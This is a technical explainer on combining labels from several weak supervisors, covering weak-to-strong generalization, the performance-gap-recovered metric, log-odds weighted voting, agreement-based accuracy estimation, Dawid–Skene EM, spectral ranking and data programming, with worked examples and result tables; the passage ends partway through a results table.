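# Learning How Much to Trust Each of Several Weak Supervisors

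## What does it mean to learn weights over weak supervisors?

Machine-learning models usually learn from examples with correct labels, such as a photograph labeled with the animal in it or an exam question paired with its answer. For many tasks, nobody has enough correct labels or can produce them reliably, so developers use labels from other models. A *weak supervisor* is a model, judge or verifier whose labels are often wrong but are still used for training or evaluation. Its labels are called *weak labels*, and the stronger model that trains on them is the *student*.

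Several weak supervisors labelling the same items will disagree, so each needs a *weight*, a number that sets how much its label counts in the combined label. Someone with a few thousand correct labels could score every supervisor against them and set the weights from the scores. Without correct labels, the weights have to be learned from the pattern of votes or from the student's own training, and nobody can check them directly.

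The problem is older than large language models. *WRENCH* (2021) is a benchmark of 22 datasets whose supervisors are mostly simple rules, such as "if this keyword appears, call the message spam". It distinguishes two-stage methods, which merge the votes into one label per item and then train a student on those labels, from one-stage methods, which fit the combination and the student together. No method won consistently across the datasets.

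### Weak-to-strong generalization

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on weaker models' labels, as a stand-in for a future in which humans must supervise models more capable than themselves. They finetuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then finetuned a large model on those weak labels, and separately finetuned the same large model on correct labels to estimate the best performance it could reach. The large model trained on weak labels nearly always outperformed the small model that supplied them. The researchers' explanation is that a large pretrained model already represents the task well, so the weak labels only have to draw out what it knows.

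The usual score for such experiments is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

All three terms are accuracies against correct labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. The weak supervisors, copies of an old image classifier called AlexNet, reached 54.90%. The student, a much stronger vision model, reached 67.90% after training on the combined labels of three of them and 74.49% after training on correct labels. With the weak labels, it closed 13.00 points of the 19.59-point gap, a PGR of about 66%.

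A PGR of 1 means the student did as well as it would have with correct labels. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly, errors included, scores 0, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks with a supervisor of roughly GPT-2 level. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

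PGR is a ratio, so it can be high even when there is little to recover. On one set of medical exam questions, Jeon and colleagues report a supervisor accuracy of 25.7% and a ceiling of 27.6%. The student reached 26.5%, which is a PGR of 42.6% but a gain of less than one percentage point.

These experiments also rely on correct labels more than the setting suggests. The weak supervisors were trained on them, and every number in the PGR formula depends on them. Withholding them from the student makes the test informative, but a developer who has no correct labels cannot compute a PGR.

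### Combining votes and combining probabilities

With two classes, write a supervisor's vote as +1 or −1. The combined label is the sign of the weighted sum

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where xᵢ is the vote of supervisor i and wᵢ its weight. *Majority vote* is the special case in which all weights are equal. With more classes, each class collects the weights of the supervisors that voted for it, and the largest total wins.

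Many supervisors can also give a *soft label*, a probability for each class. The usual way to combine soft labels is to multiply each supervisor's probabilities by its weight and add the results, with the weights summing to 1. The student trains to match this weighted average. Developers can fix the weights in advance, for instance at 1/n each for n supervisors, or let training adjust them, which is called *adaptive weighting*.

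The same weights can produce different answers when applied to votes and to probabilities. Suppose supervisor A has weight 0.6 and gives class 1 a probability of 0.55, while B and C have weight 0.2 each and give class 1 a probability of 0.1. Voting ignores how slightly A favors class 1, so class 1 wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Soft labels take A's low confidence into account, so class 1 gets only 0.33 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.37, and class 2 wins.

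### The best weights when the accuracies are known

If we knew how accurate each supervisor was, we could derive the best weights from Bayes' rule under three assumptions: the two classes are equally common; supervisor i is right with probability pᵢ, whichever class is correct; and the supervisors satisfy *conditional independence*, meaning that, given the correct label, knowing whether one supervisor is wrong doesn't change the probability that another is.

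Take an item with a particular set of votes. If the correct label is +1, the probability of seeing those votes is a product, with a factor pᵢ for every supervisor that voted +1 and a factor 1 − pᵢ for every supervisor that voted −1. If the correct label is −1, the factors swap. Divide the first product by the second, and each +1 voter contributes pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) while each −1 voter contributes the inverse. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

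ln [P(votes | +1) / P(votes | −1)] = x₁ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + xₙ ln(pₙ/(1 − pₙ))

Because the classes are equally common, +1 is the more probable label exactly when this sum is positive. So the best rule is a weighted vote with

wᵢ = ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)),

the log-odds that supervisor i is right. No cleverer rule using the same votes can beat it, since it already picks the more probable label for every possible pattern. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit the result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, present the same theorem, for committees of people.

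A supervisor that guesses by coin flip gets a weight of 0. An accuracy of 0.6 gives a weight of 0.41, 0.9 gives 2.20 and 0.99 gives 4.60. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, which makes a supervisor that is usually wrong useful by reversing its votes. Each weight depends only on that supervisor's own accuracy, not on the other supervisors.

If three supervisors have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, majority vote is right when all three are right (probability 0.324), when the strong one and exactly one weaker one are right (0.432), and when only the two weaker ones are right (0.036). That adds up to 79.2%, compared with 90% for the best supervisor alone. The log-odds weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The two weaker supervisors have a combined weight of only 0.81, so they can never outvote the best one, and the weighted vote always gives its label, with an accuracy of 90%.

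All of the difference comes from items on which the two weaker supervisors agree with each other and disagree with the strong one. The strong supervisor is right and the other two are wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the reverse happens with probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. On these items the strong supervisor is therefore four times as likely to be right as wrong, but majority vote always follows the weaker two.

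Putting all the influence on one supervisor can therefore be the correct answer and not a malfunction. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, in *Are Two Better than One?*, give the test for groups of three: majority vote beats the best member if any two log-odds weights add up to more than the third. For larger groups, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that the optimally weighted vote beats every single member unless one member's weight is at least as large as all the others' combined. Two other groups, both from Shapley and Grofman, pass these tests:

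| Accuracies | Best supervisor alone | Majority vote | Log-odds weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 90.0% |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 90.0% | 87.7% | 92.7% |
| 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 | 70.0% | 71.9% | 71.9% |

In the five-member group, the two strong supervisors decide whenever they agree, and the three weaker ones break the tie when the strong two disagree. In the last group, no member can outvote the other two, so the log-odds rule and majority vote give the same answers.

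Weaker supervisors count for more, relative to stronger ones, as the number of classes grows. Ai and colleagues derive a weight of ln((K − 1)p/(1 − p)) for a supervisor of accuracy p when there are K classes. This assumes that a supervisor's errors spread evenly over the wrong answers, which they arrange by shuffling the answer options at random. With six or more classes, the two supervisors of accuracy 0.6 outvote the one of accuracy 0.9 when they agree. When there are many wrong answers, two independent errors rarely land on the same one, so agreement between weak supervisors is better evidence that they are right.

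The derivation applies to votes and does not carry over to averages of soft labels. Scaled to sum to 1, the weights 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41 become about 0.73, 0.13 and 0.13. If all three supervisors vote for the same class, a weighted average of their votes gives that class a probability of 1, while Bayes' rule gives 0.95. If the two weaker ones dissent, the average gives the strong supervisor's class 0.73, while Bayes' rule gives 0.80. The winning class is the same, but a student trained on the probabilities gets a different target.

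Conditional independence is the assumption most likely to fail. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) calls it "often implausible" for language models that act as judges, because they share training data, architectures and prompts. Without independence, the best rule has to consider the whole pattern of votes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) does this for groups of up to 13 language models, which can produce up to 8,192 vote patterns, by counting which label was correct more often for each pattern. Both this counting and measuring the accuracies p₁ to pₙ directly require correct labels, though statistical methods can estimate the accuracies from how often the supervisors agree.

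### Three goals that come apart

Jeon and colleagues report that their adaptive weights produce better students. They also report that the weights are higher for more accurate supervisors, which they interpret as an ability to "automatically identify trustworthy supervision". A method can train a better student, give more accurate supervisors higher weights, or produce a more accurate combined label without doing the other two.

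Weights can produce the best possible combined label even if they rank the supervisors incorrectly. In the group with accuracies 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, the weights 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 favor the worst supervisor, but the combined label is still the best possible because any two supervisors outvote the third. Shapley and Grofman point out that optimal weights are almost never unique. For their five-member group, the weights 0.32, 0.20, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.15 work exactly as well as the log-odds weights, although they give different weights to the first two supervisors, who are equally accurate. We cannot distinguish such sets of weights by checking the combined labels, even against correct ones.

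The combined label can be poor even when the weights rank the supervisors correctly, because the sizes of the weights matter as well as their order. If supervisors with accuracies 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 get weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the best supervisor has the largest weight, but the other two still outvote it when they agree, and accuracy falls back to the 79.2% of majority vote.

The student adds another gap, because it does not exactly copy its training labels. *Learning Hyper Label Model for Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2022) describes a method whose combined labels were no better than majority vote on three datasets, yet the students trained on them did better. The suggested reason is that the method's probabilities carried more information than bare votes. Students can also do worse than their labels. In *WRENCH*, majority vote had an average F1 score (which balances missed names against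 false alarms) of 64.4 on tasks such as marking disease names in text, while a small neural network trained on those labels scored 62.5.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show with a small example why a supervisor's accuracy does not determine what a student learns from it. They train a linear student and measure squared error in two hypothetical cases. In both, the supervisors' average error is 5, made up of one component of size 4 and another of size 1. The student can represent only one of these components, so the other drops out in training. The student would also have an error of 2 even with correct labels. Its total error is therefore 2 + 1 = 3 in the case where the large component drops out, which is less than the supervisors' 5, and 2 + 4 = 6 in the case where the small one does, which is more.

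Experiments with real language models support the same conclusion. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained students on weak labels for 12 supervisor-student pairs across 15 language tasks. Students improved less when their errors were more similar to their supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of that reflects the difference in accuracy between the two models, but a correlation of −0.35 remained after controlling for it. So a good student is weak evidence that the learned weights favor the accurate supervisors, and weights that do favor them don't guarantee a good student.

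Calling a student "better" also requires saying what it is better than. Li and Cai distinguish three comparisons: the student may beat the combined label it trained on, beat the best single supervisor, or match a student trained on correct labels. Suppose a student trains on the majority vote of the supervisors with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 and reaches 88%, while a student trained on correct labels reaches 95%. Its PGR is 72% measured against the average supervisor (70% accurate), 56% against the majority vote, and −40% against the best supervisor. The developer would have done better to use the best supervisor's labels directly.

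## How can reliability be estimated without correct labels?

Without correct labels, the accuracies used in the log-odds rule must be estimated from the supervisors' votes. Accurate supervisors tend to agree with each other because they all respond to the same hidden label, while a supervisor that guesses agrees with the others only by chance. With at least three supervisors and a few assumptions, the rates of agreement determine each one's accuracy.

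### What agreement reveals

With votes coded as +1 and −1, the product of two votes is +1 when the supervisors agree and −1 when they disagree. Suppose the two classes are equally common, two supervisors have accuracies p₁ and p₂ on both classes, and their errors are conditionally independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). They disagree with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂. Subtracting the second from the first gives the expected product:

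E[x₁x₂] = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

We can call 2p − 1 the supervisor's strength. It is 1 for a perfect supervisor, 0 for a coin flip and −1 for one that is always wrong. A developer can estimate the left side of the equation just by counting agreements on unlabelled items.

One pair of supervisors is not enough. A product of 0.32 could come from strengths of 0.8 and 0.4, or from 0.64 and 0.5. A third supervisor adds two more products, which makes three equations for three unknowns. Take accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, so that the strengths are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Supervisors 1 and 2 agree on 66% of items, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 54%, which gives products of 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Multiply the two products that involve supervisor 1 and divide by the third. The strengths of the other two cancel:

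0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.64 = 0.8²

The square root returns the strength of 0.8, and so the accuracy of 0.9. The same step gives 0.4 and 0.2 for the others.

With real data the products are only estimates, and when the divisor is small, a small error in it can change the result a lot. On 1,000 items, chance typically moves a measured product by about 0.03. If the 0.08 is measured as 0.11 and the other two products are exact, supervisor 1's estimated accuracy falls to 0.84. If it is measured as 0.05, the estimated strength is 1.01, which is impossible. Having more supervisors helps because it gives a choice of which product to divide by. In *Spectral Methods meet EM*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) use a version of this formula for any number of classes. For each supervisor, they pick the two others whose agreement with each other is furthest from chance, which keeps the denominator large.

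Raw agreement is also misleading when supervisors favor one class. Two supervisors that ignore the item and answer +1 at random 90% of the time agree on 82% of items. The average product of their votes is 0.64, the same as for two independent supervisors that are each 90% accurate. The covariance corrects for this by subtracting the product of the two average votes, which gives 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0 for the random pair.

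### What has to be assumed

The calculation needs at least three supervisors whose accuracy is above or below chance. If the third guesses at random, both products that include it are 0, and the formula divides 0 by 0.

This approach also requires the supervisors to be conditionally independent, meaning that their errors are unrelated once the correct class is known. Ranking the supervisors requires independence within every pair, and some of the methods below require it within every group of three or across all the supervisors at once. When this assumption fails, supervisors that share mistakes can look more accurate than they are. The approach also assumes, less obviously, that a supervisor's chance of error depends at most on the correct class, not on how hard the item is.

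Even if all of this holds, the votes may fit two sets of accuracies equally well. Changing every accuracy p to 1 − p reverses the sign of each strength, because 2(1 − p) − 1 = −(2p − 1), but the product of any two strengths stays the same. Supervisors with accuracies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 therefore produce the same products, 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08, as supervisors with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. If the classes are equally common, the two groups also produce every pattern of votes equally often, so more unlabelled data cannot distinguish them.

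The votes leave only the overall sign undetermined. If the third supervisor had an accuracy of 0.4, its products with the other two would be negative, so we could tell that it tends to disagree with them, but not which side is right. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, settle this by assuming that more than half of the supervisors beat chance. For supervisors with a single accuracy each, Zhang and colleagues assume instead that the average accuracy is above chance. The two assumptions can lead to opposite answers. With accuracies of 0.95, 0.45 and 0.45, the average is above one half, but most of the supervisors are below it. Under the first assumption, we would choose the flipped solution and reverse the vote of the only good supervisor.

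Outside knowledge can also determine the sign. If a developer knows that 80% of the items are positive, a supervisor with an accuracy of 0.9 on both classes should answer +1 on 74% of them, and one with an accuracy of 0.1 should do so on 26%.

### The Dawid–Skene model

The best-known method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, which deals with patient records. These records contain measurement errors, and the patient's true response may be unavailable. The model gives each supervisor a *confusion matrix*, a table with one row for each correct class and one column for each label the supervisor can give. The entry Cᵢ(l, c) is the probability that supervisor i answers c when the correct class is l. With two classes, the matrix is determined by two numbers, the *sensitivity*, which is the accuracy on positive items,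 and the *specificity*, which is the accuracy on negative items.

Both the matrices and the correct labels are unknown, but either would be easy to estimate from the other. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between them:

1. The starting guess is usually the majority vote on every item.
2. The *maximization step* treats the current labels as correct and counts. Cᵢ(l, c) becomes the share of class-l items on which supervisor i answered c. Once the labels are probabilities, an item that has a probability of 0.7 of belonging to class l counts as 0.7 of an item. The frequencies of the classes come from the same count.
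3. The *expectation step* applies Bayes' rule to each item. For every class l, it multiplies the frequency of l by each supervisor's probability of giving its actual answer if l were correct, and then scales the results to sum to 1. This produces a soft label.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the numbers stop changing.

We can work through this with the three supervisors from before, assuming that each has a single accuracy and that there are enough items to ignore chance. They agree with the majority vote on 85%, 81% and 73% of items, which gives the first estimates. The estimates for the weaker two are far too high because their own votes help form the majority. The next round gives 0.825, 0.769 and 0.661. After five rounds the estimates are 0.82, 0.75 and 0.62, still some way from the true values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as "slow but sure".

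No round of expectation-maximization can make the observed votes less probable under the model, but the process can stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones without being the best overall. If every supervisor starts with an accuracy of 0.5 on both classes, the expectation step gives each item even odds, the maximization step estimates only how often each supervisor uses each label, and nothing changes after that. A start that is mostly wrong can lead to a solution with the classes swapped. A zero in a confusion matrix is also a problem, because a single vote can then permanently rule out a class. Zhang and colleagues raise any entry of their starting matrices below a small threshold, by default one in a million.

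Their main contribution is a better starting point for EM. They divide the supervisors into three groups, treat each group's average answer as one supervisor, and solve for the groups' confusion matrices from how the answers vary together in pairs and in threes. From these they estimate each supervisor's matrix and use the results to start EM. They prove that under certain conditions even one round of EM then gives nearly the best accuracy any method could achieve. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, had already proved that a variant of the Dawid–Skene method has an exponentially small error rate and accurately estimates the workers' abilities.

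Zhang and colleagues tested both starting points on labels that online workers had given to real items. The figures are error rates against correct labels:

| Task | Items | Workers | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene, majority start | Dawid–Skene, new start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 108 | 39 | 24.1% | 11.1% | 10.1% |
| Textual entailment | 800 | 164 | 10.3% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Document quality | 19,033 | 762 | 34.9% | 30.0% | 29.8% |
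| Dog breeds | 807 | 52 | 19.6% | 16.7% | 16.9% |
| Search relevance | 2,665 | 177 | 26.9% | 15.7% | 15.9% |

Dawid–Skene beat majority vote on all five datasets. Bad starts are a real risk, but the choice of start made little difference here. The same experiments included three other methods that exploit agreement but use simpler models of the workers, and these did less well. Two of them handle only two classes, so there were 11 results in all, nine of them worse than majority vote. One method had an error rate of 49% on textual entailment. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these methods rely on idealized assumptions that real data do not meet.

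### Ranking supervisors with an eigenvector

Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, avoid the starting guess altogether. They measure each classifier by its *balanced accuracy* π, the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Write b for the share of positive items minus the share of negative ones. They prove that if two classifiers' errors are conditionally independent, the covariance of their votes is

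(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1)(1 − b²)

This extends the earlier identity to unbalanced classes and to classifiers that are more accurate on one class than the other. In a table of these covariances, each off-diagonal entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. The diagonal entries don't fit this pattern because each is a classifier's covariance with itself, so the method replaces them with values that do. For our three supervisors, those values are 0.64, 0.16 and 0.04.

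Multiplying the completed table by the list of strengths (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) gives the same list scaled by 0.84. Such a list is called an *eigenvector* of the table, and standard software finds it directly. Sorting its entries ranks the classifiers by balanced accuracy. The overall sign remains ambiguous, as before.

The *spectral meta-learner* uses these entries as voting weights. These weights approximate the best rule when all classifiers are close to chance, but they give too little weight to a very good classifier. Suppose the accuracies are 0.95, 0.75 and 0.75, so the strengths are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. The two weaker classifiers then outvote the best one whenever they both disagree with it, and the combined label is right 91.9% of the time. With the log-odds weights, which are 2.94, 1.10 and 1.10, the best classifier always determines the label, which is then right 95% of the time. Parisi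 and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be suboptimal when one classifier is much better than the rest.

They first simulated 100 independent classifiers labelling 600 items, with balanced accuracies between 0.3 and 0.8. The most accurate classifier had the largest eigenvector entry in at least 80% of runs and one of the five largest in more than 99%. They then trained 33 standard classifiers on different subsets of each of 17 real datasets from fields such as medicine and finance. On the datasets where errors were close to independent, the spectral meta-learner and EM performed similarly, whichever start EM used. On others, the typical classifier was barely better than chance, and EM sometimes gave poor results when started from majority vote. Starting it from the spectral meta-learner's labels avoided these failures. Across all the datasets, EM's median balanced accuracy was at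 least as high with this start as with majority vote.

The covariance table also provides a partial check on the assumptions that doesn't require correct labels. If the assumptions hold, one eigenvector should account for nearly all of the table. It accounted for more than 80% in the first group of datasets, but only 51% on average in the group with weak classifiers.

Ranking is less than measuring, though. The factor 1 − b² scales all the covariances together, so a perfect classifier on data that are 80% positive has the same entry, 0.8, as a classifier with a balanced accuracy of 0.9 on balanced data. Jaffe and colleagues solve this by estimating b as well. If the classifiers are independent in threes, the average product of three votes, each with its own average subtracted, is

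−2b(1 − b²)(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1)(2πₖ − 1)

The pairwise covariances determine the strengths up to a known scale, so b is the only unknown. Jaffe and colleagues' second method tries many values of b and keeps the one that makes the observed votes most probable. It was more accurate in their simulations, but it requires all the classifiers to be jointly independent.

Once b is known, each classifier's average vote and strength determine its sensitivity and specificity. With balanced classes, the sensitivity is (1 + average vote + strength)/2 and the specificity is (1 − average vote + strength)/2. A classifier with an average vote of −0.39 and a strength of 0.59 has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.99. Jaffe and colleagues use these estimates in the exact Bayes rule instead of the approximation used in the spectral meta-learner.

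Jaffe and colleagues' main test on real data used 19,000 telescope recordings, which ten classifiers sorted into gamma rays and background. Each classifier trained on its own 200 examples. The new rule beat the spectral meta-learner in all 30 repetitions, by about 2% on average, and both methods clearly beat majority vote. Results on four other datasets were similar.

Reliability is harder to estimate when there are more than two classes. Comparing each class with all the rest recovers how often a supervisor is right on each class. However, Jaffe and colleagues prove that two-way splits of the classes, together with pairwise covariances, cannot in general reveal which wrong answers the supervisor gives. Finding these requires using the votes of three or more supervisors at a time, as in the method of Zhang and colleagues, or the full Dawid–Skene calculation.

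### From people and classifiers to hand-written rules

Data programming, which Ratner and colleagues introduced in 2016, applies the same idea to supervisors that are short programs. A user writes *labelling functions*, which are simple rules, like the earlier keyword test for spam, that abstain when they don't apply. A *label model* uses the pattern of votes to estimate how reliable each rule is and gives each item a soft label. A student trained on those labels can label items that no rule covers. Snorkel, which followed in 2017, is the best-known software for this.

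Abstentions make reliability harder to estimate. If two rules each vote on 5% of 10,000 items, independently of each other, they both vote on only about 25 items, and their agreement rate must be estimated from those. In a simulation with conditionally independent rules, *WRENCH* found that label models differed most when the rules varied widely in accuracy or rarely voted. As the rules voted more often, all the label models improved and their results converged.

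A more recent benchmark, BoxWRENCH, by Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, uses harder tasks and more carefully written rules. One task is to find unfair clauses in terms of service, where more than 90% of the examples belong to a single class. Another is to classify relations between chemicals and proteins, and a third is to recognize which of 18 kinds of request a user is making to a voice assistant. In each case, a student trained on the combined weak labels and then on a small set of correct ones. These are the scores with the smallest sets, which had 12, 100 and 127 correct labels:

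| Source of weak labels | Unfair clauses (F1) | Chemical relations (accuracy) | Voice requests (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 15.3 | 62.5 | 81.1 |
| Dawid–Skene | 15.3 | 61.0 | 79.7 |
| Snorkel | 13.2 | 61.7 | 81.1 |
| FlyingSquid | 10.9 | 60.6 | 75.1 |
| No weak labels | 10.9 | 50.4 | 75.3 |

FlyingSquid solves for the accuracies in groups of three supervisors, much like the calculation at the start of this section. On two of the three tasks, it did no better than ignoring the rules. Majority vote and Dawid–Skene did best overall in *Stronger Than You Think*, although the gaps between the first three rows are mostly within the variation between runs. Training on correct labels afterwards may also have hidden some differences in label quality.

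Learned weights improved on majority vote for crowd workers, but not reliably for rules. This is partly because majority vote doesn't estimate accuracies, so it avoids errors in estimating them. It does implicitly treat the annotators as independent and equally reliable, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) points out. If they are about equally reliable, the best weights are nearly equal, and estimating them mostly adds noise. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) chooses majority vote for a group of eleven language models partly for these reasons, citing earlier studies in which majority vote beat Dawid–Skene for groups of 10 to 20 fairly good annotators.

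Label models are still used. *SALUS* (2026) looks for wrong answers in benchmarks that test whether AI systems can turn questions into database queries. It builds labelling functions from the output of several AI agents and combines them with a label model. To support this design, it reports an average correlation of only 0.081 between functions that draw on different kinds of evidence. But a low correlation between votes is weak evidence that errors are independent, because by the agreement identity, the votes of accurate, independent supervisors should correlate. Two independent supervisors that are each right 64% of the time on balanced classes have a correlation of about 0.08, and so might two more accurate ones whose errors tend to fall on different items.

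### When one weight per supervisor is not enough

A supervisor's "yes" and "no" often differ in strength as evidence, but a single weight treats them as equally strong. The classifier with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.99 misses many positives but almost never raises a false alarm. Its "yes" therefore multiplies the odds that the item is positive by 0.60/0.01 = 60, while its "no" divides them by only 0.99/0.40, or about 2.5.

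Suppose three independent classifiers all have this profile, the classes are balanced, and one classifier answers "yes" while the other two answer "no". The odds in favor of "yes" are 60/2.5², or about 10 to 1. A weighted vote wrongly picks "no", because the three are equally reliable and any sensible method gives them equal weights. Across all items, majority vote is right 82.4% of the time, while answering "yes" whenever at least one classifier does is right 95.3% of the time.

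Parisi and colleagues show that when every supervisor votes on every item and there are only two classes, the best rule is still a weighted sum of votes, with a constant added for each supervisor. Together, the constants only shift the threshold at which the answer changes from "no" to "yes". If different supervisors vote on different items, the threshold has to change from item to item.

Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, measured the effect in a simulation with 1,500 items and 12 annotators. Five were experts with accuracies of 0.85 to 0.97, five were mediocre (0.58 to 0.72) and two were usually wrong (0.35 to 0.50). Each item received three, five or seven votes. In one version, the annotators were equally accurate on both classes. In the other, each was 10 points worse on positives and 10 points better on negatives,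 so that their average accuracy stayed the same. These are the shares of labels that each method recovered:

| Errors | Votes per item | Majority vote | One weight each | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both classes | 3 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 88.2% |
| Same for both classes | 7 | 91.0% | 93.2% | 97.0% |
| More missed positives | 3 | 79.4% | 79.4% | 88.1% |
| More missed positives | 7 | 86.8% | 88.4% | 97.5% |

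With seven votes, majority vote dropped by more than four points and the single-weight rule by almost five when errors depended on the class, while Dawid–Skene did not drop. Its lead over the single-weight rule grew from 3.8 points to 9.1.

That lead overstates the benefit of a confusion matrix, because the test compared it with a poor single-weight rule. Each annotator's weight starts at 1, rises by 0.1 when they agree with the combined label, and falls by 0.1 when they disagree, with a maximum of 2. The weight of anyone who agrees more often than not drifts up to the maximum, and in the version with equal errors, the median expert and the median mediocre annotator both finished there. Beskorovainyi did not test log-odds weights, which have no such cap. The growth in the lead between versions is better evidence of the benefit than the lead's size, since the rule had the same flaw in both.

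Better labels helped one classifier more than another. In a follow-up with equal errors and three votes per item, Beskorovainyi trained text classifiers on the combined labels. A classifier that used short sequences of letters improved from an F1 score of 0.956 with majority vote to 0.973 with Dawid–Skene. A simpler one that used whole words scored 0.952 with either method.

Confusion matrices become harder to estimate as the number of classes grows. With K classes, each supervisor has K(K − 1) separate error rates, which is 2 for two classes and 90 for ten. In one BoxWRENCH dataset, 209 rules sort banking questions into 77 classes. Full matrices for these rules would require estimating more than 1.2 million numbers from 9,003 training examples. Zhang and colleagues prove that estimating a single accuracy per supervisor requires much milder conditions on the number of items.

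A compromise is to keep the full matrix but start from the belief that supervisors are usually right. The manual for Stan, a programming language for statistical models, suggests a prior equivalent to 2.5 × K imaginary answers for the correct class and one for each wrong class, where K is the number of classes. With two classes, this prior expects each supervisor to be right five times out of six until the votes indicate otherwise. It steadies the estimates for supervisors that have voted on few items. It also favors the solution in which most supervisors beat chance, an assumption that can't be established from agreement alone.

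## How were several weak models first combined to train a stronger one?

In 2024, four groups combined several weak neural networks to train a stronger one. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) fixed each supervisor's weight in advance. *Co-Supervised Learning* (Liu and Alahi, 2024) used the student's current guess to pick one specialist for each item. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2024) and *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (Sang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used *boosting*, an older technique that trains weak models one after another, each concentrating on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Label models base the weights on agreement between the supervisors, but none of the four groups' main methods did.

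| Method | What gets a weight | Where the weight comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Each supervisor | Preset by the developers |
| Liu and Alahi | One specialist per item gets 1, the rest get 0 | Agreement with the student's current guess |
| Boosting (Agrawal and colleagues, Sang and colleagues) | Each training example and each supervisor | Errors on examples with correct labels |

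### Preset weights

The simplest method in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong* computes the student's loss against each supervisor's label separately and adds up the results:

L = λ₁ CE(f(x), y₁) + … + λₙ CE(f(x), yₙ)

Here f(x) is the student's list of class probabilities, yᵢ is supervisor i's label and λᵢ is that supervisor's preset weight. CE is cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers. For a label that names a single class, it is minus the logarithm of the probability the student gives that class. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so if the weights sum to 1, training with this loss is the same as training on the weighted average of the supervisors' soft labels.

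Cui and colleagues argue that a few weak labels are only a small sample of the opinions a larger group would give, so the student should estimate the distribution they were drawn from. In their evidential version, the student outputs a positive number αₖ for each class instead of a probability. These numbers define a *Dirichlet distribution*, a distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. The student's probability for class k is αₖ/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of all the α's and measures the amount of evidence. With two classes, the outputs (8, 2) and (80, 20) both give the first class a probability of 80%, but the second output represents much more certainty because its α₀ is 100 rather than 10.

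If a supervisor chooses class k, the loss for that label is

log α₀ − log αₖ + c × R

The first two terms equal −log(αₖ/α₀), which is ordinary cross-entropy. If the label is the first class, they come to 0.22 for both (8, 2) and (80, 20). R penalizes evidence for classes that the supervisor didn't choose, and c sets the size of the penalty. R is 0.19 for (8, 2) and 2.05 for (80, 20). When supervisors disagree, the loss for each label penalizes evidence for the others' classes, which discourages the student from being very certain. The full method applies this loss to every class in proportion to the supervisor's probability for it, then adds up the supervisors' losses with the same λ's. These are preset, so the method doesn't learn which supervisor to trust.

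The method also borrows an idea from Burns and colleagues. Part of the loss uses the student's own most probable class as the label, so the student acts like an extra supervisor. This part's share of the loss grows from zero during training.

In the main experiment, five language models with 0.8 to 1.4 billion parameters judged whether answers to science exam questions were correct. Their accuracies ranged from 68.5% to 73.1%. The student, Qwen-7B, reached 89.8% with correct labels. These are the student's accuracies with weak labels, with equal weights wherever the method needs preset ones:

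| Source of weak labels | Without the student's own guesses | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Best single supervisor | 83.2% | 84.3% |
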